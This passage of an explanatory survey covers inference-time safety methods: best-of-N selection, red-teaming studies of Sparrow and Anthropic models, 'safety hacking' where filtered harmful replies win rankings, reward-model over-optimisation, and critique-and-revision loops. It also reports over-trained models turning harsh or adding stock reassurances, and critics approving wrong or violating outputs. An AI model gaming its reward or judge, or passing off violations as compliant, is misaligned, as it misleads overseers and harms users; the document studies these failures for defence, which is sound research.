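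$$D_{\text{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that this expression is in general only an upper bound, because real generators can produce the same output more than once. An assistant that always gives the same refusal, for example, has a divergence of zero for any N. The bound is 0.19 for two drafts, 1.8 for 16 and 5.2 for 500. Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7, so best-of-N output diverges slowly from the generator's ordinary output as N grows.

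Choosing among N drafts can make any given reply at most N times as likely, because the chance that it appears among N drafts is at most N times its chance of appearing in one. If the assistant writes a compliant reply once in a million attempts, 500 drafts will almost never include one. But a harmful reply that it writes once in a thousand attempts could become its usual answer when N is in the thousands, if the recogniser scores that reply above the others.

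*Soft best-of-N* keeps the drift bounded by picking one of the N drafts at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, so a higher-scoring draft is more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. As N grows, the result approaches the generator's own distribution reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the divergence from this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. According to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), the result's divergence from the generator exceeds that of the limiting distribution by at most $\log 2$, about 0.7, however many drafts one draws.

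### Sparrow and the 2022 red-teaming study

DeepMind's Sparrow was an early assistant that used a model of rule violations to choose its replies. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They showed paid participants one rule at a time, asked them to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether it had. They used the answers to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. They also trained a second model to predict which of several replies people would prefer.

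For each turn, Sparrow writes eight replies, four from its own knowledge and four based on web searches, and returns the one with the highest value of

$$R=\frac{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pr}}}+e^{\bar R_{\text{pr}}}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $R_{\text{pr}}$ is the preference score, $\bar R_{\text{pr}}$ is its average, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor is the predicted chance that people would prefer the reply to an average one.

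The second factor is a geometric mean, which dilutes the effect of a single violation. If the product covers all 23 rules, a reply that certainly follows 22 of them and has a 1% chance of following the last still gets a second factor of 0.82. It beats an average reply that breaks no rules if people would prefer it to the average reply 62% of the time. Using the lowest rule score instead of the mean would avoid this weakness.

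The version that combined reinforcement learning with selection broke the targeted rule in 8% of these adversarial conversations, and did best of all versions on both violations and preferences. It isn't clear how much of this is due to selection. Glaese and colleagues found that people consistently preferred answers chosen by selection, but attribute the fall in violations to training. Their methods did not help with five rules, including those on medical advice, legal advice and stereotypes. They had collected fewer examples of violations for these rules, to protect participants from upsetting material, and web searches often turned up pages that supported the rule-breaking answer.

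Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compared selection and training more directly in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of Anthropic's models. One method, which the paper calls rejection sampling, is closer to best-of-N. A prompted model wrote 16 replies, a preference model ranked them by harmlessness, and the attacker saw the top two. Another model was trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the same preference model's scores.

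The models that used selection were the hardest to attack at every size, according to the attackers' ratings. The trained model matched them on harmlessness score at the largest size, 52 billion parameters. That score came from the same preference model that had chosen the replies and guided the training, so it is biased in favour of both methods. The attackers' ratings are more independent, but reviewers who read 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

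The selected replies also tended to be harmless because they avoided the question, even though the preference model had also learned from helpfulness ratings. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once, during training, while best-of-16 requires generating and scoring 16 drafts for every reply.

### Selection with an explicit safety limit

Later studies score helpfulness and harm with separate models, which makes it possible to limit harm and then choose the most helpful reply. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining the scores. One subtracts a multiple of a reply's harm score from its helpfulness score. The other gives a very large penalty to any reply whose harm score exceeds a fixed limit, so that the most helpful reply within the limit is chosen. The table shows the share of replies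 over the limit on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety test prompts.

| Generator | Single draft | Best-of-200, cost subtracted | Best-of-200, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, without safety training | 70.5% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| Beaver-7B-v3, with safety training | 24.1% | 14.2% | 2.2% |

The hard limit gave fewer violations and more helpful replies with both generators, even though its replies had a higher average cost with Alpaca. Subtracting the cost from the reward still favours safer replies when they are already well within the limit, and it lets a high enough reward outweigh a violation. A low average cost is therefore a poor guide to how often a system breaks the limit.

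Selecting a reply from 200 drafts took 58 seconds, compared with about one second for a single draft. With 500 drafts, Alpaca took 145 seconds and still exceeded the budget in 34.3% of cases under the hard limit.

The same cost model selected the replies and labelled the violations, so by construction it recognised every violation. Under the hard limit, best-of-500 should return a violation only when all 500 drafts are over the budget. The 34.3% violation rate therefore reflects a lack of safe drafts, not errors in judging them. If the chance of a draft complying had been 29.5%, Alpaca's average, for every prompt, 20 drafts would have left fewer than one prompt in a thousand without a safe reply. The failures must be concentrated in prompts for which Alpaca almost never writes a safe reply. Ji and colleagues' own method, InferenceGuard, steers the reply while the model is writing it, and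 reduced violations to 9.0% on the same prompts.

Subtracting a cost requires a choice of multiplier. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find it by calibration. They score each reply by

$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

where $c$ is the harm cost and $\lambda$ works as a price on harm. The operator sets a ceiling $\tau$ on the average cost, and the generator writes 20 replies to each of 2,000 sample prompts. For any given $\lambda$, one can estimate the average cost of the replies that the combined score would favour. This average never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the lowest price that meets the ceiling. To allow for differences between the sample prompts and those that the system will meet in use, Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data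 and use the 97.5th percentile of the results.

The penalty weight on harm must rise steeply as the ceiling on the average harm score gets lower. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-20 by reward alone gives an average harm score of −3.5, where lower is safer. A ceiling of −4 needs a penalty weight of 0.6, −4.25 needs 1.7 and −4.5 needs 17.4. No weight can reach −5, because the generator doesn't write safe enough replies often enough. The method also controls only the average, so many very safe replies can offset a few severe violations.

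Chittepu and colleagues then graded the replies to 1,024 test prompts with different reward and cost models. By this measure, calibrated best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that leave the generator unchanged, but not as well as a model trained with Safe RLHF, which optimises reward under a limit on cost. When GPT-4o-mini graded the replies instead, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference to best-of-20, although a higher $\lambda$ did make replies safer with the methods that steer text token by token. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it was in effect giving a single grade for quality. That may well explain why $\lambda$ made so little difference to best-of-20, but the only evidence that $\lambda$ affects harm in best-of-N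 comes from learned cost models.

### Why choosing magnifies a judge's errors

When the same model selects replies and grades the results, as in Ji and colleagues' experiments, its mistakes don't show up in the grades. An imperfect recogniser gives a reply the score $\hat r=r+e$, where $r$ is the reply's true quality and $e$ is the error. The reply with the highest score is likely to have both high quality and a large positive error.

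If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the apparent one:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]-\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}\left(\hat r-\mathbb{E}[\hat r]\right)$$

When the judge's errors and the drafts' quality have equal standard deviations, half of the apparent gain is error. More drafts still improve the result, but by less than the scores rise. They help even less if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, because the highest scores then come mainly from errors. If those errors also favour bad replies, more drafts make the result worse.

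*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using one reward model in place of human judgement and training others on its labels. When selection by a trained model became strong enough, the replies began to score worse on the first model. As KL divergence increased, best-of-N improved the replies faster than reinforcement learning did, but also over-optimised them faster. Larger generators gained less from selection but over-optimised about as much.

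Training the recogniser on more data raises the peak quality, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled up to 8,192 replies per prompt and found that the best achievable gain in quality grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of human-style training comparisons. As $M$ increased 500-fold in the experiments, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rose only from 2.5 to 3.6.

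### Safety hacking

A company that wants replies to be both safe and helpful might discard every draft that a safety filter rejects and return the most helpful of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can fail even with a very accurate filter. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned reply passes the filter but breaks the real norm.

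The failure has two stages. First, the filter passes some violations, which *contaminate* the set of accepted drafts. For a single message, the share of accepted drafts that are violations is the $v$ that remains after rejection sampling. Ranking by helpfulness may then *amplify* the problem by placing these violations above the compliant drafts. For example, when a user asks for someone else's address, the reply that contains the address answers the question best.

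Wachi and colleagues' main theorem depends on who wins at the top of the ranking. For any score $t$, let $A(t)$ be the probability that a single draft is compliant, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $B(t)$ be the same probability for a violation. Safety hacking is certain to occur if no compliant draft beats $t$ while at least one violation does, so its probability is at least

$$(1-A(t))^N-(1-A(t)-B(t))^N$$

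Suppose 1% of drafts are violations that pass the filter and score higher than any compliant reply can. At the highest compliant score, $A(t)$ is then 0 and $B(t)$ is 0.01. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least 63% with 100 drafts and at least 99% with 500. More generally, if violations become overwhelmingly more common than compliant replies at the very highest scores, this probability tends to 1 as N grows.

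High average accuracy does not prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a generator with only two possible replies, a compliant one and a rare violation that passes the filter and gets a slightly higher reward. If the violation has probability $\varepsilon$, the typical errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. But the system returns the violation whenever it appears among the $N$ drafts, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a violation that occurs once in a thousand drafts, this probability reaches 95% at about 3,000 drafts. Selection can make any reply at most $N$ times likelier, so the violation stays rare when $N$ is far below $1/\varepsilon$.

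In a simulation of this process, 39% of drafts are compliant and pass the filter, 1% are violations that pass, and the filter correctly stops the other 60%. Compliant drafts have a true reward of 0.8 and violations 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for compliant drafts and 1.0 for violations. With one draft, 2.3% of the replies that pass the filter are violations. With 8,192 drafts, this rises to 99.96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.786 to 0.200.

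The violation rate rises because of the wider spread of errors. Among 8,192 drafts, about 3,200 are compliant, and their highest score will be around 1.5. Only about 80 are accepted violations, but their highest score will be around 2.6. The ranking causes the increase, since choosing at random among the accepted drafts keeps the violation rate near its starting point however many there are.

To see whether this happens with real models, Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 replies to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the replies, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. They used a different classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, as the ground truth for whether a reply was harmful. The share of returned replies that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one sampled reply per request to 13.4% with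 256.

The increase came from the ranking. With 256 drafts, 1.6% of returned replies were harmful because no harmless draft had passed the filter, and another 11.7% were harmful because a harmful draft scored higher than an available harmless one. As N grew, failures of the first kind became rarer and failures of the second kind became more common. Replacing Llama Guard with another filter, ShieldGemma, gave the same pattern with a smaller overall increase.

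Replacing the reward model with a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2, reversed the result. The share of harmful replies fell to 6.8% at 256 drafts, although the drafts and the filter's decisions were the same. One likely reason is that Beaver's developers trained it on ratings of helpfulness and left harm to a separate cost model, so Beaver may give higher scores to replies that comply with harmful requests.

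A perfect judge choosing among the accepted drafts would have reduced harmful replies from 9.1% to 1.6%. Ranking with Skywork closed about 31% of that gap, while ranking with Beaver widened it by about 57%. These estimates are rough because the rates cover only prompts where at least one draft passed the filter, and more prompts meet this condition as N grows.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stop ranking the drafts and return the first one that passes the filter, or a random one that passes. The filter still makes errors, but ranking no longer amplifies them. The company then loses the helpfulness that ranking added, which may be why it wanted several drafts.

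*Pessimistic selection* is a compromise. Wachi and colleagues cap the reward scores and choose among the accepted drafts at random, giving each a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off. A high score makes a draft more likely to win, but no draft can dominate. Let $C$ be the average factor by which this weighting increases the probability of the replies it returns. The rate of safety hacking then satisfies

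$$|\text{rate}-v|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,v\,(1-v)}$$

for any number of drafts. A stronger preference for high scores allows a larger $C$. If 2% of accepted drafts are violations and $C$ is 2, the rate can't exceed 16%. This is a weak guarantee, but plain best-of-N has none that holds for every N.

Pessimistic selection can't remove violations that the filter has passed, and it also makes a good reward model less effective. With Skywork and 256 drafts, it returned harmful replies in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. Its guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the operator doesn't know whether the reward model ranks harmful replies low. An operator who knows that it does will get better results from ordinary ranking.

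Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that keeping the whole distribution close to the generator's is too conservative, because it penalises every unusual reply, including unusually good ones. Their method, *caution*, lowers the scores of individual replies on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network predicts badly when a reply is unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

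$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $T$ gives the reward model's features and $P$ the small network's prediction of them. The extra computation for each draft is about as large as the cost of scoring it.

Yu and colleagues tested caution on reasoning problems with known answers, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, selecting drafts by the reward model alone gave 79.3% accuracy with the best number of drafts but only 71.5% with 512. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512.

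The small network was trained only on GSM8K questions, so Yu and colleagues also tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% when the reward model alone chose the reply. Adding the caution penalty raised the final figure to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar reply gave 22.1%. The reward model made selection worse on these tasks, and the penalty only partly corrected this.

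These gains may not carry over to norms. A cautious preference for familiar replies works when bad replies are unusual, as replies that exploit a reward model's flaws tend to be. But if an assistant leaks addresses in a fifth of its replies, a leaked address is not unusual. For messages where most drafts leak, the preference could even favour the violation.

Stopping early is another way to limit the pressure on the recogniser, and it also saves computation. It requires a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models lack. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain one by letting the people who compare replies reject all of them. They fix the score of this outside option at zero, so that for $J$ replies the probability of choosing reply $i$ is

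$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

A positive score then means that people would choose the reply rather than reject all the options. The standard for rejection can vary with the prompt, so a reply to a factual question may have to be more precise than a poem.

The system divides its budget of drafts into small batches. After each batch, it takes the highest-scoring draft and stops if the score is above the threshold. If no draft passes, the system can abstain or return the best one, depending on whether the operator cares more about reliability or about always giving an answer.

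Rho and Lee tested this on a film-review sentiment task. With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable replies that the system accepted more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. One would expect this if some prompts rarely produce a good draft, since each extra draft is another chance for a bad one to pass. A strict threshold with abstention reduced these false acceptances by 70%. A setting designed for speed stopped at the first acceptable draft and was 22% faster than the baseline on average.

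A strict threshold leads to more drafts and more abstentions. When the phone company's system abstains, a member of staff has to answer the brother's message. That is manageable for one message in a hundred, but not for the 36% that a weak generator would leave unanswered after five drafts.

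## Critique and revision of a draft

Selection discards every draft that fails, even one that needs only a single sentence removed. The alternative is to repair the draft, in a loop of four steps:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The recogniser compares the draft with a written norm and describes any violation it finds.
3. The generator takes the message, the draft and the critique as its input and writes a new version.
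4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the critique finds no fault or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Revision can produce replies that selection almost never finds, because a critique changes the prompt, and a reply that was very rare under the old prompt may be common under the new one. However, revision can also introduce a violation into a draft that had none, which selection can't do because it always returns one of the original drafts.

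### Who writes the critique

The simplest critic is the generator itself, which needs only a second prompt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve AI agents through written feedback, identifies circularity as the weakness of this approach. The critic shares the generator's blind spots and cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Copies of one model that criticise each other tend to agree for the same reason.

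A separate judge avoids some of these shared mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses a language model as a safety critic that names the type of violation and marks the offending words. The critic was about 98% accurate on 100 handmade examples. The researchers graded all 100 by the severity of the violation, so the set seems to contain no compliant replies, in which case the result doesn't measure false rejections.

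An exact checker is a program that tests the norm directly, such as a word count or a search for a banned software library. The phone company could write one that compares each address in a draft with the address on the customer's own record. It would catch the sister's street, but not a hint such as "it's going to the flat above the bakery". Tayal and colleagues add that a model can misjudge what caused a problem even after receiving an accurate report from a tool.

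Researchers have largely moved away from having models critique their own outputs unaided. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising outputs bases its critique on an external signal, such as a search result or the outcome of running code.

### Repairs and spoiled drafts

Let $c$ be the share of first drafts that comply, $f$ the share of violations that the loop repairs, and $h$ the share of compliant drafts that it spoils. The final compliance rate is then

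$$c'=c(1-h)+(1-c)f$$

If 70% of drafts comply, and the loop repairs 40% of violations and spoils 10% of compliant drafts, compliance rises to $0.63+0.12=0.75$. A better generator might comply 95% of the time and have a better loop, which repairs 60% of violations and spoils only 5% of compliant drafts. Its compliance still falls, to $0.9025+0.03=0.9325$, because there are now 19 compliant drafts for every violation.

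Revision helps when the repairs outnumber the spoiled drafts, so that $(1-c)f>ch$. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

$$c<\frac{f}{f+h}$$

The break-even point is 80% in the first example and 92.3% in the second. If $f$ and $h$ stay the same in every round, compliance moves towards the break-even point, $f/(f+h)$, from either side, and each round multiplies its distance from that point by $1-f-h$. In the first example, compliance rises from 70% to 75%, 77.5% and 78.8%, but never passes 80%. Real loops usually do worse, because the violations that survive one round tend to be the hard ones.

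The two rates depend on three separate abilities. Suppose the loop revises only the drafts that the recogniser flags. With a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $b$,

$$f=(1-a)\,r,\qquad h=b\,s$$

where $r$ is the chance that revising a violation fixes it and $s$ is the chance that revising a compliant draft breaks it. Take a recogniser with $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, and a generator with $r=0.8$ and $s=0.2$. The loop repairs 72% of violations and spoils 1% of compliant drafts, so it helps any generator that complies less than 98.6% of the time. If it revised every draft regardless of the verdict, the break-even point would fall to 80%.

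With an exact checker, $a$ and $b$ are both zero. The loop never revises a compliant draft, so it cannot reduce compliance, and its success depends only on $r$. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a study of robot planning, measures these abilities separately: how often a model revises an unsafe plan, how often it leaves a safe plan alone, and how many further plans it needs to make an unsafe one safe.

### Constitutional AI

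The best-known use of critique and revision to make a model follow norms is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then use a fixed request to ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. The model writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the idea.

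The requests came from a "constitution" of 16 principles, many of them similar. Each prompt went through four rounds, and the software picked a principle at random for each round. A preference model trained on human comparisons gave the replies higher harmlessness scores after every revision, but lower helpfulness scores. Bai and colleagues read the replies and found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They also warned that the preference model's scores are less reliable at the high end.

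These conditions suited the loop because almost every first draft was harmful, so $c$ was close to zero and there were few compliant drafts for revision to spoil. A company that applied the same requests to ordinary customer messages would mostly be rewriting replies that were already compliant.

The critiques often contained inaccurate or exaggerated accusations, but the revisions were still less harmful than the drafts. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques improved the harmlessness scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The revision request already lists the kinds of content to remove, which may be why large models didn't need a critique.

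Four rounds take nine generations per reply: a draft, four critiques and four revisions. Bai and colleagues reduced this to one by fine-tuning a model on the revised replies. The training data covered 182,831 harmful prompts, and also included the helpful model's replies to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep the new model useful. Crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than the purely helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either.

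In a second stage of training, a model chose which of two replies better followed the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harm in reinforcement learning. This produced the least harmful models in the study. But with too much of this training, the models became overly harsh towards users or added stock reassurances to most replies.

A model fine-tuned on revisions also learns any mistakes in them. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) had Qwen3-8B-Instruct write eight repairs for each of its own safety failures as an agent. Some repairs were still unsafe, and others were invalid, incomplete or only refusals. The method therefore uses a verifier to score every repair before any enters the training data.

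### Self-Refine and its critics

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to seven tasks without any training. A single model wrote the draft, then gave feedback and revised for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt. The examples of feedback in the prompt quoted the faulty phrase and proposed a change.

The task closest to following a norm was writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts. Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's score on this task from 44 to 67 and GPT-4's from 15 to 45. Most of the gain came early. Averaged over three models, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

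Specific feedback led to better revisions than generic feedback or none. When asked to rewrite a review to express the opposite sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it revised without feedback.

Revision barely improved answers to school mathematics problems, because the model missed most of its errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good, but only 74.8% were right, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

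Later the same year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified three problems with the evidence for self-correction. One was that some earlier studies had used the true answers to decide when to stop, so the loop never revised a correct answer. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 89.0% after two rounds. The true answers act as an oracle recogniser, so the share of the gap closed is about −325%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, whereas the oracle would have raised it to 84.3%, so its share is −14%. GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a correct answer than to repair a wrong one.

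A revision loop can also appear to work because the first prompt was poor. In a task where the output had to include given concepts, Madaan and colleagues described this requirement more fully in the feedback prompt than in the prompt for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8, higher than any result with revision. Revising that draft with the original feedback prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

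The third problem is that revision requires extra generations, which could instead be used to sample more answers. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which copies of ChatGPT criticised each other's answers to the mathematics questions. With nine responses per question, this method got 83.0% right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2%. A fair test of revision therefore has to compare it with selection using the same number of generations.

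Research on moral norms has a similar problem with the first prompt. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid harmful content, without telling it what was wrong with its reply. When the model continued pieces of text, toxicity fell over several rounds and levelled off after about six. On questions about social stereotypes and on attempts to get around safety training, performance peaked in the first round and stayed the same. In that round the instruction was part of the question and the model had no earlier reply to revise, so the whole gain on these two tasks came from stating the norm at the start. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) also casts doubt on whether such models reflect on their answers in any depth, and concludes that their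 self-correction of stereotypes depends on shallow heuristics.

### Leaving good drafts alone

A few studies report both how many violations a model repairs and how many good answers it spoils, so the break-even point can be calculated. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) reports both for three norms. The safety test used 445 offensive French sentences that three models had all translated when they should have refused, and 482 harmless sentences. Each model then had to reconsider its translations. GPT-4o-mini withdrew 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. Because a model could repair a violation just by refusing, the results mainly measure detection. Gemini 1.5 Flash withdrew only 36.3% of the offensive translations, and Llama 3.2 3B became less helpful without becoming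 much safer.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) compares tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. In the most checkable task, the model had to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula came out true. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. When the five models revised their answers on this task, they removed 65.66% of their errors on average, and none changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all items. On general reasoning and expert knowledge tasks, that share reached 13.25%.

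In the largest comparison, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

The table gives $f$, $h$ and the break-even point for some of these results. For the tasks without a norm, a correct answer counts as compliant.

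| Study | Test | Repaired, $f$ | Spoiled, $h$ | Break-even | Actual $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Offensive translations, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 2.2% | 97% | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gender-biased replies | 77% | 5.7% | 93% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Partisan replies | 100% | 12.3% | 89% | 50% |
| Stav and colleagues | Logical formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 100% | 76% |
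| Stav and colleagues | Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 34% | 35% |
| Zhang | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 19.1% | 65% | 17% |
| Zhang | Reading, Llama-3.1-70B | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | 89% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on mathematics even though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, because it had so few correct answers to begin with. On the reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Its initial accuracy was so high that it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

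Half the drafts in the three norm tests are violations by design, which makes the critique-and-revision loop look more effective than it would be in use. A model in use may already give balanced answers to 95% of political questions, and revision at the rates in the table would reduce that share to about 88%.

Stav and colleagues got more encouraging results than Huang and colleagues, probably because their models are newer and some of their tasks are easier to check. Depending on the type of task, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned between none and 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Revision tended to help more on the kinds of reasoning problem that two other models rated as easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. However, Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so their results don't show whether it beats drawing several answers and choosing one.

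The wording of the revision request affects how many answers are repaired and how many are spoiled. Zhang gave 11 models five different requests on the reading test, starting from the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while requests that pushed the model to change its answer spoiled more answers than they repaired. In Liu and colleagues' safety test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on the prompt.

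A further remedy is to predict from the first answer whether a revision will help. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from features such as the model's confidence. On the reading test, always revising cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only when the classifier predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0%. The classifiers can also block useful revisions. On causal inference, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier to decide when to revise produced no gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that the test questions were new to every classifier.

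### Violations that the critic misses

A loop can avoid spoiling correct drafts by never changing any draft. Zhang had OLMo-3-7B decide whether to keep or change each of its answers to 1,319 mathematics questions, 533 of which it had answered correctly. Unclear verdicts counted as "keep". The model kept every answer that the software could read, right or wrong, so both $f$ and $h$ were zero. The average change in accuracy was also zero, but that figure alone would not show that the model had detected no errors.

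A critic can also be slightly too lenient, which matters most when violations are rare. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models programming tasks with six rules each, such as a ban on a particular library. One model designed the program, another wrote it and a third checked it against the rules. The checking models reported 96.3% compliance, while an automatic rule check found 95.0%, so the models' reported violation rate was about a quarter too low. When the two checks disagreed, the model was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11. Tang had earlier seen a much larger gap with another model, but withdrew that result after finding that a platform fault had produced identical files for every task.

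The automatic check also made errors. In Tang's main experiment, it reported 73 violations at first and 47 after it was corrected. Some rules, for example, had flagged banned words in comments, which don't affect the program. Such a checker is exact only if its code captures the rule correctly. A revision loop using the uncorrected check would have made the generator rewrite compliant programs.

A rigid format can also make critiques worse. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested Qwen3-8B on 100 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model had to diagnose its mistake and try again. It wrote freely in one condition, while in the other the software blocked any token that would break a fixed format, so the model had to pick one of five error types and then state a rule for correcting the error.

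Accuracy was 50% with free critiques and 38% with the fixed format, a difference just short of statistical significance ($p=0.059$). In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed the error to the formatting of its answer, and on 58 questions it repeated this diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. The software had already compared the answer with the true one and flagged it to the model as wrong, so the model's failure was in finding the fault. The list of error types may have contributed to this by including formatting as an easy option. A company that wants critiques in a standard form could let the model write freely first and convert the result afterwards, though Zhou did not test this.

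### Correct criticism and failed repairs

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models did not have to detect violations themselves. A program listed every remaining violation in each draft and decided whether the final version passed. Each of the 19 models could revise a draft up to eight times, stopping as soon as it satisfied every constraint. The study used 480 cases of each of three tasks: writing an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases, placing given words in set positions, and writing a required number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or observing limits on sentence length.

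Final success, averaged over the three kinds, ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest models can therefore repair nearly all violations of this kind. Smaller models varied greatly, and their size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact length in 79.4% of cases, compared with only 30.0% for Qwen3 32B. Yet Qwen3 32B succeeded in 97.9% of the cases with forbidden words and sentence limits.

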